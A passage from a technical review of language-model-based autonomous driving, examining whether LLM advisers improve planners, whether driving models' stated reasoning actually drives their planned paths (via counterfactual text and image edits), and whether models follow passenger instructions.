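Because PDM-Closed can't change lanes, any adviser that can order a lane change has an advantage over it, whether or not the adviser understands traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested a simple lane-following planner with MOBIL, a standard rule that permits a lane change when the gap is safe. It reached the target lane in 52 percent of the lane-change scenarios, more often than PDM-Closed did with any of the language models (43 to 47 percent). It collided in 20 percent, within the language models' range of 13 to 23 percent. But its overall interPlan score was only 31. The two underlying planners also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the advisers.

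Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) come closer to one in *RAD-LAD*. They first improved PDM-Closed's rules to make a planner called RAD, which searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and temporarily relaxes its rules about lane direction and road edges when something blocks the way. They then added LAD, a planner built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LAD proposes a trajectory, and RAD uses its scoring rules to decide whether to accept it.

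| Planner | Ordinary scenarios (Val14) | Hard scenarios (Test14-Hard) | Unusual scenarios (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.12 | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD, with better rules | 92.31 | 80.53 | 72 |
| RAD with LAD | 92.35 | 81.36 | 74 |
| LAD alone | 78.40 | 70.77 | 40 |

Better rules added 30 points on interPlan, and the language-based planner added 2 more. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in these benchmarks comes from geometric problems, such as finding a way around an obstacle. They still expect language to matter in ambiguous situations, such as negotiating who goes first.

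LAD contributes more in unusual scenarios than in ordinary ones, as one would expect if general knowledge helped with the unusual ones. But an average gain of 2 points over 80 scenarios is 160 points in total, which could come from turning two failures into successes. A second planner without a language model might also have supplied RAD with a few useful trajectories. Ghosh and colleagues' tests of LAD alone suggest that language improves its performance modestly. On the hard scenarios, adding static objects such as cones and barriers to LAD's input raised its score by 8.8 points, while adding the language model and its text training raised it by 1.9.

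The comparison is also somewhat unfair to language models. Ghosh and colleagues developed RAD's rules partly on other interPlan scenarios, so they knew what kinds of obstacle the car would meet. Llama-7B gained its 11 points without such preparation. The main argument for a language model is that nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. Testing that argument would require situations that the rule-writers hadn't foreseen. Researchers can build more scenarios with interPlan's tools, as *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) did, but rule-writers will soon know those too.

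### Replacing the language model with an untrained network

*Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces AsyncDriver and has one of the most useful controls. AsyncDriver's language model, Llama2-13B, reads the scene and the route instructions but doesn't generate text. The planner receives the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, and a learned weight sets how much it influences the plan.

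The planner, GameFormer, scored 62.05 alone and 65.00 with the language model. Chen, Ding and colleagues replaced the language model with ordinary network layers that had no pretraining, and kept the rest of the design. This scored 63.27 with small layers and 63.59 with large ones, so the large layers achieved about half of the 2.95-point gain without a pretrained language model. The other half could come from pretraining, the language model's much greater size, or its extra training on driving questions.

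When AsyncDriver queried the language model only once, at the start of a scenario lasting about 15 seconds, it still beat GameFormer by more than a point, which was a good part of the full gain. That part can't depend on the language model reacting to later events.

These results come from Hard20, a set of 279 nuPlan scenarios on which PDM-Closed had scored badly. Such scenarios aren't necessarily edge cases. When Hallgarten and colleagues searched the ordinary nuPlan set for PDM-Closed's failures, they found 51. Of these, 20 came from faults in the simulation, such as placing the car off the road at the start, 8 involved other cars behaving unrealistically, and 13 were basic planning failures, such as getting stuck at a stop line. A higher score on a set chosen this way is therefore weak evidence that a planner handles rare situations better.

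### Knowing when to ignore the adviser

In AsyncDriver, deciding when to use the language model's advice mattered almost as much as having it. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept AsyncDriver's planner and language model fixed and trained only a gate. On each frame, the gate can trigger a request for new advice, reuse the last advice or ignore it.

| When AsyncDriver consults its language model | Score on Hard20 | Seconds per frame |
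|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 |
| Every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 |
| When the gate decides (19% of frames) | 67.28 | 0.32 |

Adding the language model raised the score by 3.0 points, and adding the gate raised it by another 2.3. The score fell to 66.71 without the option to ignore advice, so the gate helped by suppressing bad advice as well as by choosing better moments to ask the model.

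Ang and colleagues also tried fixed schedules for querying the language model on each of 14 scenario types. The best schedule varied by type, from every frame to every fiftieth frame, and for one type never querying the model was best. In one drive straight ahead, the model's advice was harmful for about a second and a half, and the gated version avoided a collision that the original had.

As with BLUE's gate for SimLingo, the benefit may have little to do with language. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested when to use a slow adviser and did not test whether language reasoning is necessary.

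### Advice based on an old picture

A slow language model's output describes the road as it was when the model started processing. In ETA, Hamdan and colleagues address this delay by having a large model process a camera frame from half a second earlier and predict what its output for the current frame would be. A small model processes the current frame, and the planner combines the outputs of both models.

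This system scored 69.5 on CARLA's Bench2Drive with a delay of 50 milliseconds, while the small model alone scored 61.3. When the researchers left out the training that taught the large model to forecast, the score fell to 54.9, so outdated information was worse than none. Without the small model, success at emergency braking fell from 60 to 16 percent, probably because a forecast can't account for a car that has only just braked. Hamdan and colleagues ran each reduced version with only one seed, but the differences are large.

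ETA's large model is CLIP's image encoder, which generates no text, so the 8-point gain is not evidence that language reasoning helps. Language-based systems can also tolerate some delay. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports that using scene understanding from one second earlier had only a minor effect on planning.

ETA also tested replacing the forecasts with the large model's real output for the current frame. The score fell to 60.7 when the replacement was made only during the test, but was 74.1 when the driver was also trained on the real output. A driver adapts to the adviser it trained with, so switching to a different adviser can make it drive worse, even if the new one is more accurate. If an adviser took part in training, a fair test without it needs a planner trained to drive alone.

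### A language model that retunes the controller

Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, put the language model further from the steering wheel. Their vehicle is a model car at one-tenth scale. It uses a model predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the steering and acceleration that minimise a cost over the next moments while respecting fixed limits. In simplified form, the cost at each step is

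*q*₁ × (distance from path)² + *q*₂ × (speed error)² + *q*₃ × (heading error)² + a penalty for abrupt control

The language model reads two seconds of positions, speeds and distances to the walls, and judges whether the car is doing what a person asked. If not, it writes a correction such as "increase speed", and in a second step it changes the weights *q* or the limits. For "Reverse the car!", it set both the minimum and maximum speed to −1 m/s.

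Baumann and colleagues measured four tasks in simulation: staying away from the walls, holding a given speed, reversing and driving smoothly. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, compressed to run on the car, reduced the average speed error from 1.6 to 0.2 m/s and the reversing error from 4.6 to 1.3 m/s. It did not make the driving smoother. The unmodified controller never received the instructions, so much of the improvement comes from giving the task to only one version. A short table linking each instruction to suitable settings would be a fairer baseline.

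Bad settings could also make the driving much worse. When a smaller model without fine-tuning or added hints about the controller was told to reduce jerkiness, the measure of unwanted acceleration rose from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². On the physical car, the model took about 5.5 seconds per answer, and the researchers give only individual examples, such as reversing after hitting a wall. The model receives no information about other road users, so these tests provide little evidence about edge cases in traffic. Talk2Drive has tested spoken requests in a full-size car.

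### Controls for an adviser

To find out what the language in an adviser contributes, researchers could keep the planner, the trigger and the list of permitted actions, and replace only the source of the advice:

- **Random advice** picks any permitted action. If it rescues a stuck car as often as the language model does, the trigger and the manoeuvres are doing the work.
- **Shuffled advice** reuses the language model's answers from other scenes. It keeps the model's habits, such as often choosing to wait, but removes the connection to the current scene.
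- **A rule-based adviser** gets the same map and object list as the language model. Its authors should finish it before they see the test scenarios.

In a simulator, researchers can also test the advice more directly by saving the state when the planner queries the language model, then continuing from there once with the advice and once without. Ang and colleagues use this comparison to define harmful advice as advice that lowers the later driving score by more than a set amount.

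The results should list rescued and spoiled routes separately, because an average can hide both. Suppose a share *p* of all situations is unusual, and the adviser rescues a share *r* of those and spoils a share *s* of the ordinary ones. The net share of situations that it improves is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *s*

If one situation in 1,000 is unusual and the adviser rescues half of those, it rescues 50 in every 100,000 situations. If it also spoils one ordinary situation in 1,000, it spoils about 100 and does more harm than good. A test on 200 ordinary routes would have an 82 percent chance of containing no spoiled ones.

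The counts of rescued and spoiled routes also need different weights when a rescue gets a stopped car moving and a spoiled route ends in a collision. A trigger like LeAD's limits the harm in ordinary driving because the language model has no influence until the car has stopped.

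## Editing the model's stated reasoning

When a driving model writes "stop for the pedestrian" and the car stops, the sentence may have caused the stop, or the image of the pedestrian may have caused both the sentence and the stop. In the second case, the car would have stopped whatever the model wrote.

To test whether a model's plan depends on what its reasoning means, researchers let the model write its reasoning, change the text, and have the model plan from the changed version. Turning the text off, as the Bosch team did with SimLingo in *BLUE*, shows only whether the model drives better with text than without it.

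### Plausible, functional and faithful reasoning

Generated reasoning is plausible if it sounds right to a person. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two further properties. Reasoning is functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. Functional reasoning can be unfaithful, for example if writing the text helps only because it gives the model more computation.

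Foutter and colleagues define the strictest kind of faithfulness in terms of interventions. If *o* is everything the model receives, *z* the manoeuvre it states and *a* its trajectory, the last step of their definition amounts to

*p*(*a* | do(*z* = *z*′), *o*) = *p*(*a* | *z*′)

Here "do" means that a tester sets the stated manoeuvre to *z*′ instead of letting the model choose it. The right-hand side doesn't contain *o*, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the text. If a tester changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the model has to plan a right turn, even if there is no road on the right.

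Nobody would want a car that followed its edited reasoning in every case. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 survey, sets a more practical requirement. Changing the reasoning should change the action in a predictable way, and changing irrelevant text should not change it.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

In October 2026, a team at KAIST in South Korea published a test of this requirement in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The test covered four VLAs that connect text to planning in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues with tokens that stand for short movements. In Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, a separate network plans from the backbone's internal state. ORION's planner works from a single planning token instead of the written text.

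The scenes came from two sets of real recordings, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. For each scene, the team let the model write its reasoning and then made five separate edits:

- delete the text
- replace it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swap in the decision from another scene
- have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right
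- negate the decision with a template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the path is clear

The images, the car's recent motion and the random seed stayed the same. The team then measured the average displacement error (ADE) between the new plan and the model's own original plan, so ADE here measures change and not error. Any new wording can move a plan a little, so the team subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase produced:

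effect of an edit = ADE with the edited text − ADE with the paraphrase

The team also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's plan moved. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that movement.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
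| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the meaning of its stated reasoning. The three edits that changed the stated decision each moved its plan by 14 to 19 percent of the camera effect, while replacing the reasoning with filler moved it by 3 percent. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether the reasoning contained any real text. Changing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

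A large change in a model's plan after its stated reasoning is deleted doesn't show that the model was using the content of that reasoning. If there was nearly always text in that position during training, an empty space is an unfamiliar input and may disrupt the plan for that reason alone.

Alpamayo 1.5 has the opposite pattern. Removing its reasoning changed its planned path no more than a paraphrase did, so on average the model could plan much the same path from the images and the car's motion. False text could still change that path. A model's sensitivity to false reasoning is therefore not evidence that its true reasoning improves the driving.

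The percentages may also understate the effects, because they compare each edit with blanking the cameras, an extreme change that can make the plan end up almost anywhere. A car that fully obeyed an edit from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move only a couple of metres. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's plan 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane. A better scale would be the distance to a plan that fully carries out the edited decision, but the team did not measure that. The percentages are useful for comparing edits within one model, but they don't show what share of a decision comes from the text.

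### Erasing the object that the model names

The KAIST team also edited the images. If a model wrote that it was moving right because of a stopped truck, the team erased the truck from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The team did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's. People checked the edited frames and rejected any that still showed traces of the object.

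The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object. This is encouraging because it shows that the models' references to objects depend on the camera images. However, the new trajectory did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right around a truck. With the truck erased, its reasoning changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path hardly changed. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

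Even a perfect match between the text and the path would not have shown that the text controls the path. Erasing the truck changes the input used to produce both, so each could change without affecting the other.

### Stated and actual direction

In a third test, the team edited nothing. They selected scenes in which the model's stated reasoning described going left or right, then checked which side the planned path ended on.

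| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated direction | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This is surprising because Alpamayo 1.5's plans depended more on the meaning of its text than any other model's did. AutoVLA's plans depended much less on what its text said, yet its text and paths nearly always agreed. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the path can follow it without either influencing the other.

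Road curvature could explain some of Alpamayo's mismatches, because the team checked only whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction. For example, a car might nudge one metre to the left around a parked van while the road bends gently to the right with a radius of 1,000 metres. After 60 metres, the bend alone has moved the car about 60² / (2 × 1,000), or 1.8 metres, to the right, so the path ends about 0.8 metres to the right. This counts as a mismatch even though the car made the nudge described in the reasoning. A path can also count as a mismatch if the car returns to the middle of its lane by the end of the plan.

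Curvature is a less convincing explanation for the median distance of one centimetre. If the roads bent left about as often as right, the bends should roughly cancel out, and the "left" paths should still end further left than the "right" ones. Either the stated nudges were very small, they were over by the end of the plan, or many of them never happened. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would help show which.

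### Edited reasoning while the car drives

The KAIST tests are all open-loop. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) edited the reasoning of ORION and both Alpamayo models while the models drove in CARLA. They first replaced each model's text with an exact copy. This changed nothing, which shows that the replacement process doesn't disturb the driving.

ORION's stated changes of speed usually agreed with its actual ones. To find out why, the Uber team took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The text shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. This effect did not come from the text's meaning, since the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 metres, and the repeated word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

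Here too, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds when given text about a car ahead than with its own text, and 14.9 metres less when given text about a pedestrian. On another route, the model got stuck in all four runs, and its reasoning described obstacles that weren't there. When the team replaced this reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time.

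The most worrying test placed an obstacle in the scene and replaced the model's reasoning with a false statement that the road was clear. With its own reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With the false statement, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, so CARLA's simulated images probably weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text than it would on a real road. The Uber team therefore treats these effect sizes as upper limits.

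In the team's open-loop tests, Alpamayo-R1 responded to edits only a third to a fifth as strongly as Alpamayo 1.5. Both *VLADriveBench* and the KAIST study note that the released version of R1 lacks the reinforcement learning that 1.5 received, which may have tied 1.5's plans more closely to its text. But 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

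### Training without reasoning, images or motion history

The idea that reasoning is a by-product of planning is based on a training experiment in Song, Huai and colleagues' *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from the real drives in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example, given the correct positions of objects and the path the human driver went on to take. Song and colleagues then trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on different parts of this data.

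The table gives their planning scores over three seconds, on a scale up to 100. In the closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car.

| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, motion history, current motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
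| The same without reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| The same without motion history | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| The same without motion history or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Only reasoning and images | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The scores fell sharply only when the model lost information about the car's motion. To explain this, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which is that models plan mainly from motion and route information, not from their reasoning.

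If a model trained without reasoning scores as well as one trained with it, then a model can learn to reach that score without reasoning. The model trained with reasoning may still use it, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. Editing that model's stated reasoning tests whether its driving depends on what it wrote.

The model without images scored just as well, so reasoning about the road also has little room to improve scores on this test. Reasoning would have more room to help a model that has to work out the situation from images alone. The main comparison includes such a model with reasoning (the last row of the table), but not without it.

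Two run-time tests provide more direct evidence. In one, Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. Replacing the images with contradictory ones had just as little effect.

In the other experiment, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's motion history, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned direction reversed too. In every case they inspected, the model's reasoning still supported the correct direction, but its planned path went the opposite way. This is good evidence that the plan followed the motion history rather than the reasoning. The finding may not extend to models such as Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA trained to make the reasoning and the planned path agree.

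### Causal questions and planned paths

*CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, tests whether models understand what causes a car's behaviour, using 7,285 questions about real scenes from nuScenes. For example, a car might be approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting beside the road and a van parked on the shoulder. The car keeps going because the light is green. The pedestrian has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. A model has to tell these roles apart and answer questions such as whether the car would have kept going if the light had been red.

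The best of the 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6 percent right, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Four driving models scored below chance, including SimLingo (34.0 percent) and Alpamayo 1.5 (36.9 percent). Alpamayo 1.5 is built on a Cosmos-Reason model, so it may have lost much of its general reasoning ability when it was trained for driving. Some of these low scores could also come from answers in the wrong format, which the benchmark counts as errors. ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, apparently for this reason.

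Models that answered more questions correctly didn't plan more accurate trajectories. The correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The models also differ in training data and in how they output a path. The comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness, since a model could be bad at causal questions and still act on the reasoning it writes.

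The benchmark also tested models with prompts to plan as if something in the scene were different. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of cases and SimLingo's in 80.4 percent. But the images still showed the original scene, so a model that keeps going at a visibly green light, despite a prompt about a red one, isn't necessarily failing to reason.

Finally, the researchers replaced the reasoning of four models with five contradictory versions, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn. With the cameras on, none of these versions noticeably changed any model's path. The replacements didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path even when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history.

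This conflicts with the KAIST and Uber results for the same model, which deserve more weight. The contradictory texts were tested on a single scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light, while the KAIST team used 349 events. Without other evidence, one would expect the model to respond at least somewhat to the text, so the replacement text may also never have properly reached Alpamayo's planning network.

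### Training text that makes a model more cautious

Text can also influence a model during training. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026), Oh and Lee fine-tuned five small vision-language models on videos of accidents and normal driving. Each model had to describe the scene and then choose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. One version of each model also learned to write a counterfactual before choosing, for example that the accident would not have happened without its cause.

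The counterfactual text made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped in 45.7 percent of the cases where stopping was right, up from 21.7 percent. But it kept its speed in only 45.1 percent of the cases where that was right, down from 59.3 percent. In normal driving without an accident, it wrongly stopped or slowed down 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the version trained without the counterfactual text. Reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

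A model that had learned to recognise causes would stop more often for real dangers without stopping so much more often when there was no danger. Oh and Lee tested for this by hiding either the object that caused the accident or an irrelevant one. People changed their decision mostly when the cause was hidden. The Qwen model trained on counterfactuals changed its decision 52 percent of the time when the cause was hidden and 55 percent of the time when an irrelevant object was. The counterfactual text had changed which manoeuvres the model preferred without making its choices depend more on the object that caused the accident.

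The same bias could improve an open-loop score. Cars drive straight most of the time, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error. On ordinary driving data, training with counterfactuals cut the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways from 8.9 to 3.1 percent. Even where the human driver had moved sideways, the share fell from 17.9 to 6.0 percent. A higher score after training on reasoning text could therefore come from the model planning fewer sideways moves.

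### Rewarding reasoning that matches the action

If a model's actions don't match its stated reasoning, developers can train it with rewards for consistency between the two. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that several systems since Alpamayo-R1 have used such rewards. Foutter and colleagues went further and rewarded agreement at every step, from the image to the description, the justification, the manoeuvre and the path. A second model, Pinocchio, judged whether each step followed from the one before.

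This raised the share of fully consistent outputs to 61 percent, compared with 43 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate trajectories, but made the trajectories slightly less accurate, with an ADE of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Consistency doesn't prove that the text causes the path, as Foutter and colleagues point out, because a model can plan the path first and then write a matching explanation.

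They expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. The model trained for consistency planned a suitable response in 32 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for the version rewarded only for trajectories and 15 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The first two are the fairer comparison because they started from the same model, and they differ by only five scenes. The consistency-trained model gave a correct response in both its text and its path, for the same reason, in five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to show that consistent reasoning helps with edge cases.

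### Should a driver obey its own text?

One good reply to these results from people who build reasoning models is that reasoning text may help in training even if the finished model ignores it, which edits at run time would not reveal. Testing this requires separately trained models, as in DriveMind, but on a test where seeing the road matters. SimLingo came closer by training a model without language tasks, and found that the tasks gave no measurable benefit on familiar hazards. Oh and Lee's results show that training text can change behaviour substantially, though not necessarily for the better.

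Another reply is that a safe driving model should give images more weight than text. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the text describes a clear road, the car should stop. By that standard, Alpamayo 1.5 was dangerously wrong to follow the text in CARLA, and ORION's insensitivity to the text's meaning protects it from its own false statements. This is a fair defence of the driving, but a company still can't use a model's text to explain to a passenger or an investigator why the car braked if it would have braked with the opposite text.

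Developers therefore face a trade-off, which the Uber team also describes. When a plan depends more on the text, the text explains the plan better, but a false sentence can do more harm. This is a realistic problem, since SimLingo's commentary on Fail2Drive sometimes described vehicles that didn't exist.

Nearly all these tests are open-loop, so they could also miss effects that are small in a single plan but large over a drive. In the Uber team's open-loop test, text about a car ahead shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel in two seconds by only 0.39 metres. When the model controlled the car and received the same text at every step, the small differences added up to the 20-metre gap after 5.9 seconds.

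Most of these studies insert false text into ordinary scenes, where the images are enough to plan from. For edge cases, it would be more useful to insert true text into scenes where the model fails. SimLingo, for example, drives into walls on Fail2Drive. Researchers could replace its commentary with a correct statement that a wall blocks the road and the car must stop. If the car still hit the wall, better commentary alone would not fix the problem. If the car stopped, better commentary might help, provided that the model could learn to write it on its own.

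## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

A driving model can also receive text from outside, such as a passenger's request. A car that always turns left would appear to follow every request to turn left, so testers have to repeat each test from the same starting scene with a different request.

Language2Drive, which You and colleagues released in October 2026, consists entirely of such pairs.

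### Two requests from the same start

In each pair of runs, the car starts from the same position with the same traffic, sensor history and random seed, and only the request differs. Both requests are feasible, but carrying out one rules out the other. The model gets no route directions that would reveal the answer.

Fixed rules check the path the car drove. For a left turn, the car has to leave the junction by the left exit. To park in space B204, it has to fit inside the bay to within 0.2 metres, point within 15 degrees of the right direction and stay almost still for three seconds. A requested speed applies along a whole marked stretch of road, so a car that stops before reaching the stretch fails. Collisions and missed deadlines also count as failures.

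The benchmark has two main metrics. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the results for the two requests in a pair, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

single-request success = 100 × average of (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

paired success = 100 × average of *s*₁ × *s*₂

You et al. call these the strict instruction success rate (SISR) and counterfactual paired success (CFPS). Suppose a car is asked at each of ten junctions once to turn left and once to go straight, and it always turns left. It completes 10 of the 20 requests, so its single-request success is 50%. It never completes both requests at the same junction, so its paired success is 0%.

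A car can still match both requests in a pair by luck. If it ignored the requests and chose left or straight by coin toss each time, it would match both at a quarter of the junctions. Rerunning the test with the requests removed or shuffled would show how much luck contributes.

### The requests and the maps

The requests are of four kinds, with 16 pairs of each in the main CARLA test:

- **Single actions**, such as turning left or going straight
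- **Lasting behaviour**, such as passing a slow truck or staying behind it
- **Named places**, such as parking in space B204 or in B205
- **Programs with several steps**, such as visiting B208 and then F206, or the reverse

You and colleagues added six environments to CARLA so that scenes would have signs, numbered bays and other things a request could name. The environments are an underground car park, a port, Chinese city roads, an American-style city with detailed signs, a campus and a highway. Of the 64 pairs in the main test, 45 are on the new maps, including 24 in the underground car park. Each request comes in three wordings, so every model drives 384 times.

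A second test has 30 pairs in AlpaSim's reconstructions of real drives. A program that knew the hidden targets completed both requests in all 30 pairs, with three different seeds, so the tasks are possible. You and colleagues report the same for CARLA, though their appendix describes live checks of only 47 cases there.

### Results by model

Every value in the table is out of 100. Progress measures how far the car got along a reference path for the requested behaviour. You et al. call it a driving score, but unlike CARLA's driving score, it has no penalty for infractions.

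| Model | CARLA, single | CARLA, paired | Real scenes, single | Real scenes, paired | Real scenes, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0 | 97.2 |
| SimLingo | 7.8 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 83.1 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | – | – | 13.3 | 0 | 97.1 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69.2 |
| AutoVLA | – | – | 1.7 | 0 | 76.9 |
| OneVL | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.8 |
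| Impromptu-VLA | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.9 |
| ReCogDrive | – | – | 0 | 0 | 43.6 |

In CARLA, 93.2 percent of the successful drives had no successful counterpart in the same scene with a different instruction. The few successful pairs show that models can follow both instructions. Alpamayo 1.5 passed a slow vehicle when asked to pass and followed it when asked to follow, but in another scene it overtook a truck it had been asked to stay behind. SimLingo completed the only successful pair in the reconstructed scenes, driving at 3 to 7 km/h on one request and at 8 to 12 km/h on the other.

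In the reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and got a progress score of 97.17, but it didn't complete any pair. The progress score doesn't show that it followed the requests, because the car gets credit anywhere within 5 metres of the reference path, and the next lane is usually closer than that. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 got a progress score of 100 even though it never made the requested lane change.

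No model completed both requests of a CARLA pair in all three wordings. SimLingo followed "Turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety check after "At this intersection, go left". Chance could explain that difference, because each wording had only one run.

The models did worst on programs. They completed none of the 504 drives that involved visiting places in order, choosing a fallback or returning to a remembered place. Their only seven successes on programs came from requests to keep doing something until a certain event.

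### Ignoring a request and failing to carry it out

Most of the 93.2 percent figure follows from how rarely the models succeeded, so it doesn't by itself show that they ignore language. The six main models completed 118 of 2,304 drives, and 110 of those successes were unpaired. If a model understood every request but could carry out only a random 8 percent of them, about 92 percent of its successes would also be unpaired. For Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo, the actual share was 87 percent.

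LMDrive's score of zero complete pairs is no more informative. The model completed only 17 of the 128 distinct requests in any wording, and if those were scattered at random, the expected number of complete pairs would be about one.

Under looser rules, SimLingo completed 36 percent of the CARLA pairs and Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31 percent. These results are inconclusive because the looser rules do not always require the car to avoid the other request's outcome, so a single behaviour can sometimes satisfy both requests.

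Better evidence comes from an open-loop version that You and colleagues built from Waymo's WOD-E2E recordings. Its requests are simpler, such as to stop or keep going, and four models each completed 34 to 38 percent of them. If successes were scattered at random, the models would have completed both requests in about 12 to 15 percent of pairs. They did so in only 0 to 1.2 percent, close to the pattern of a car that always turns left.

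The planned paths also barely changed. Across 441 pairs from the same recordings, the reference paths for the two requests were 3.96 metres apart on average, while each model's two plans were 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. This is fairly strong evidence that the requests had little effect on these models, regardless of how well they can carry out a manoeuvre.

SimLingo and Alpamayo 1.5 differed in the same way when they controlled the car in the reconstructed scenes. Opposite requests moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by a median of 0.15 metres and SimLingo's by 2.6 metres. Some of the change in SimLingo's path could be ordinary variation between runs, and a larger change doesn't necessarily mean that the car did what was requested.

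### Requests that a car should not obey

You et al. also gave the models six requests in CARLA that were unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Two were to park in an occupied bay. The other four were to overtake unsafely, follow less than a second behind another vehicle, drive at 14 m/s or more despite a speed restriction, and cut in dangerously. Depending on the case, the car should refuse, use a safe fallback or carry out a restricted version of the request.

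LMDrive drove safely in five of the six cases and responded correctly in both cases that called for refusal. Alpamayo 1.5 took a forbidden action in two cases, and Impromptu-VLA did so in one. SimLingo never took a forbidden action, but none of its six drives passed the safety check. Across the six main models, none of the 24 attempts that called for a fallback or a restricted version succeeded.

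The six cases have no harmless counterparts, such as the same request to overtake when the road is clear. The results therefore can't show whether LMDrive refused because of the danger or simply didn't respond to the words, since a car that ignores every request also ignores the dangerous ones.

### Training on alternative futures

Renz and colleagues had already identified a likely cause of this problem in training data. A recorded scene normally has only one expert trajectory. If researchers write an instruction afterwards to describe that trajectory, a model can learn the right action from the image alone.

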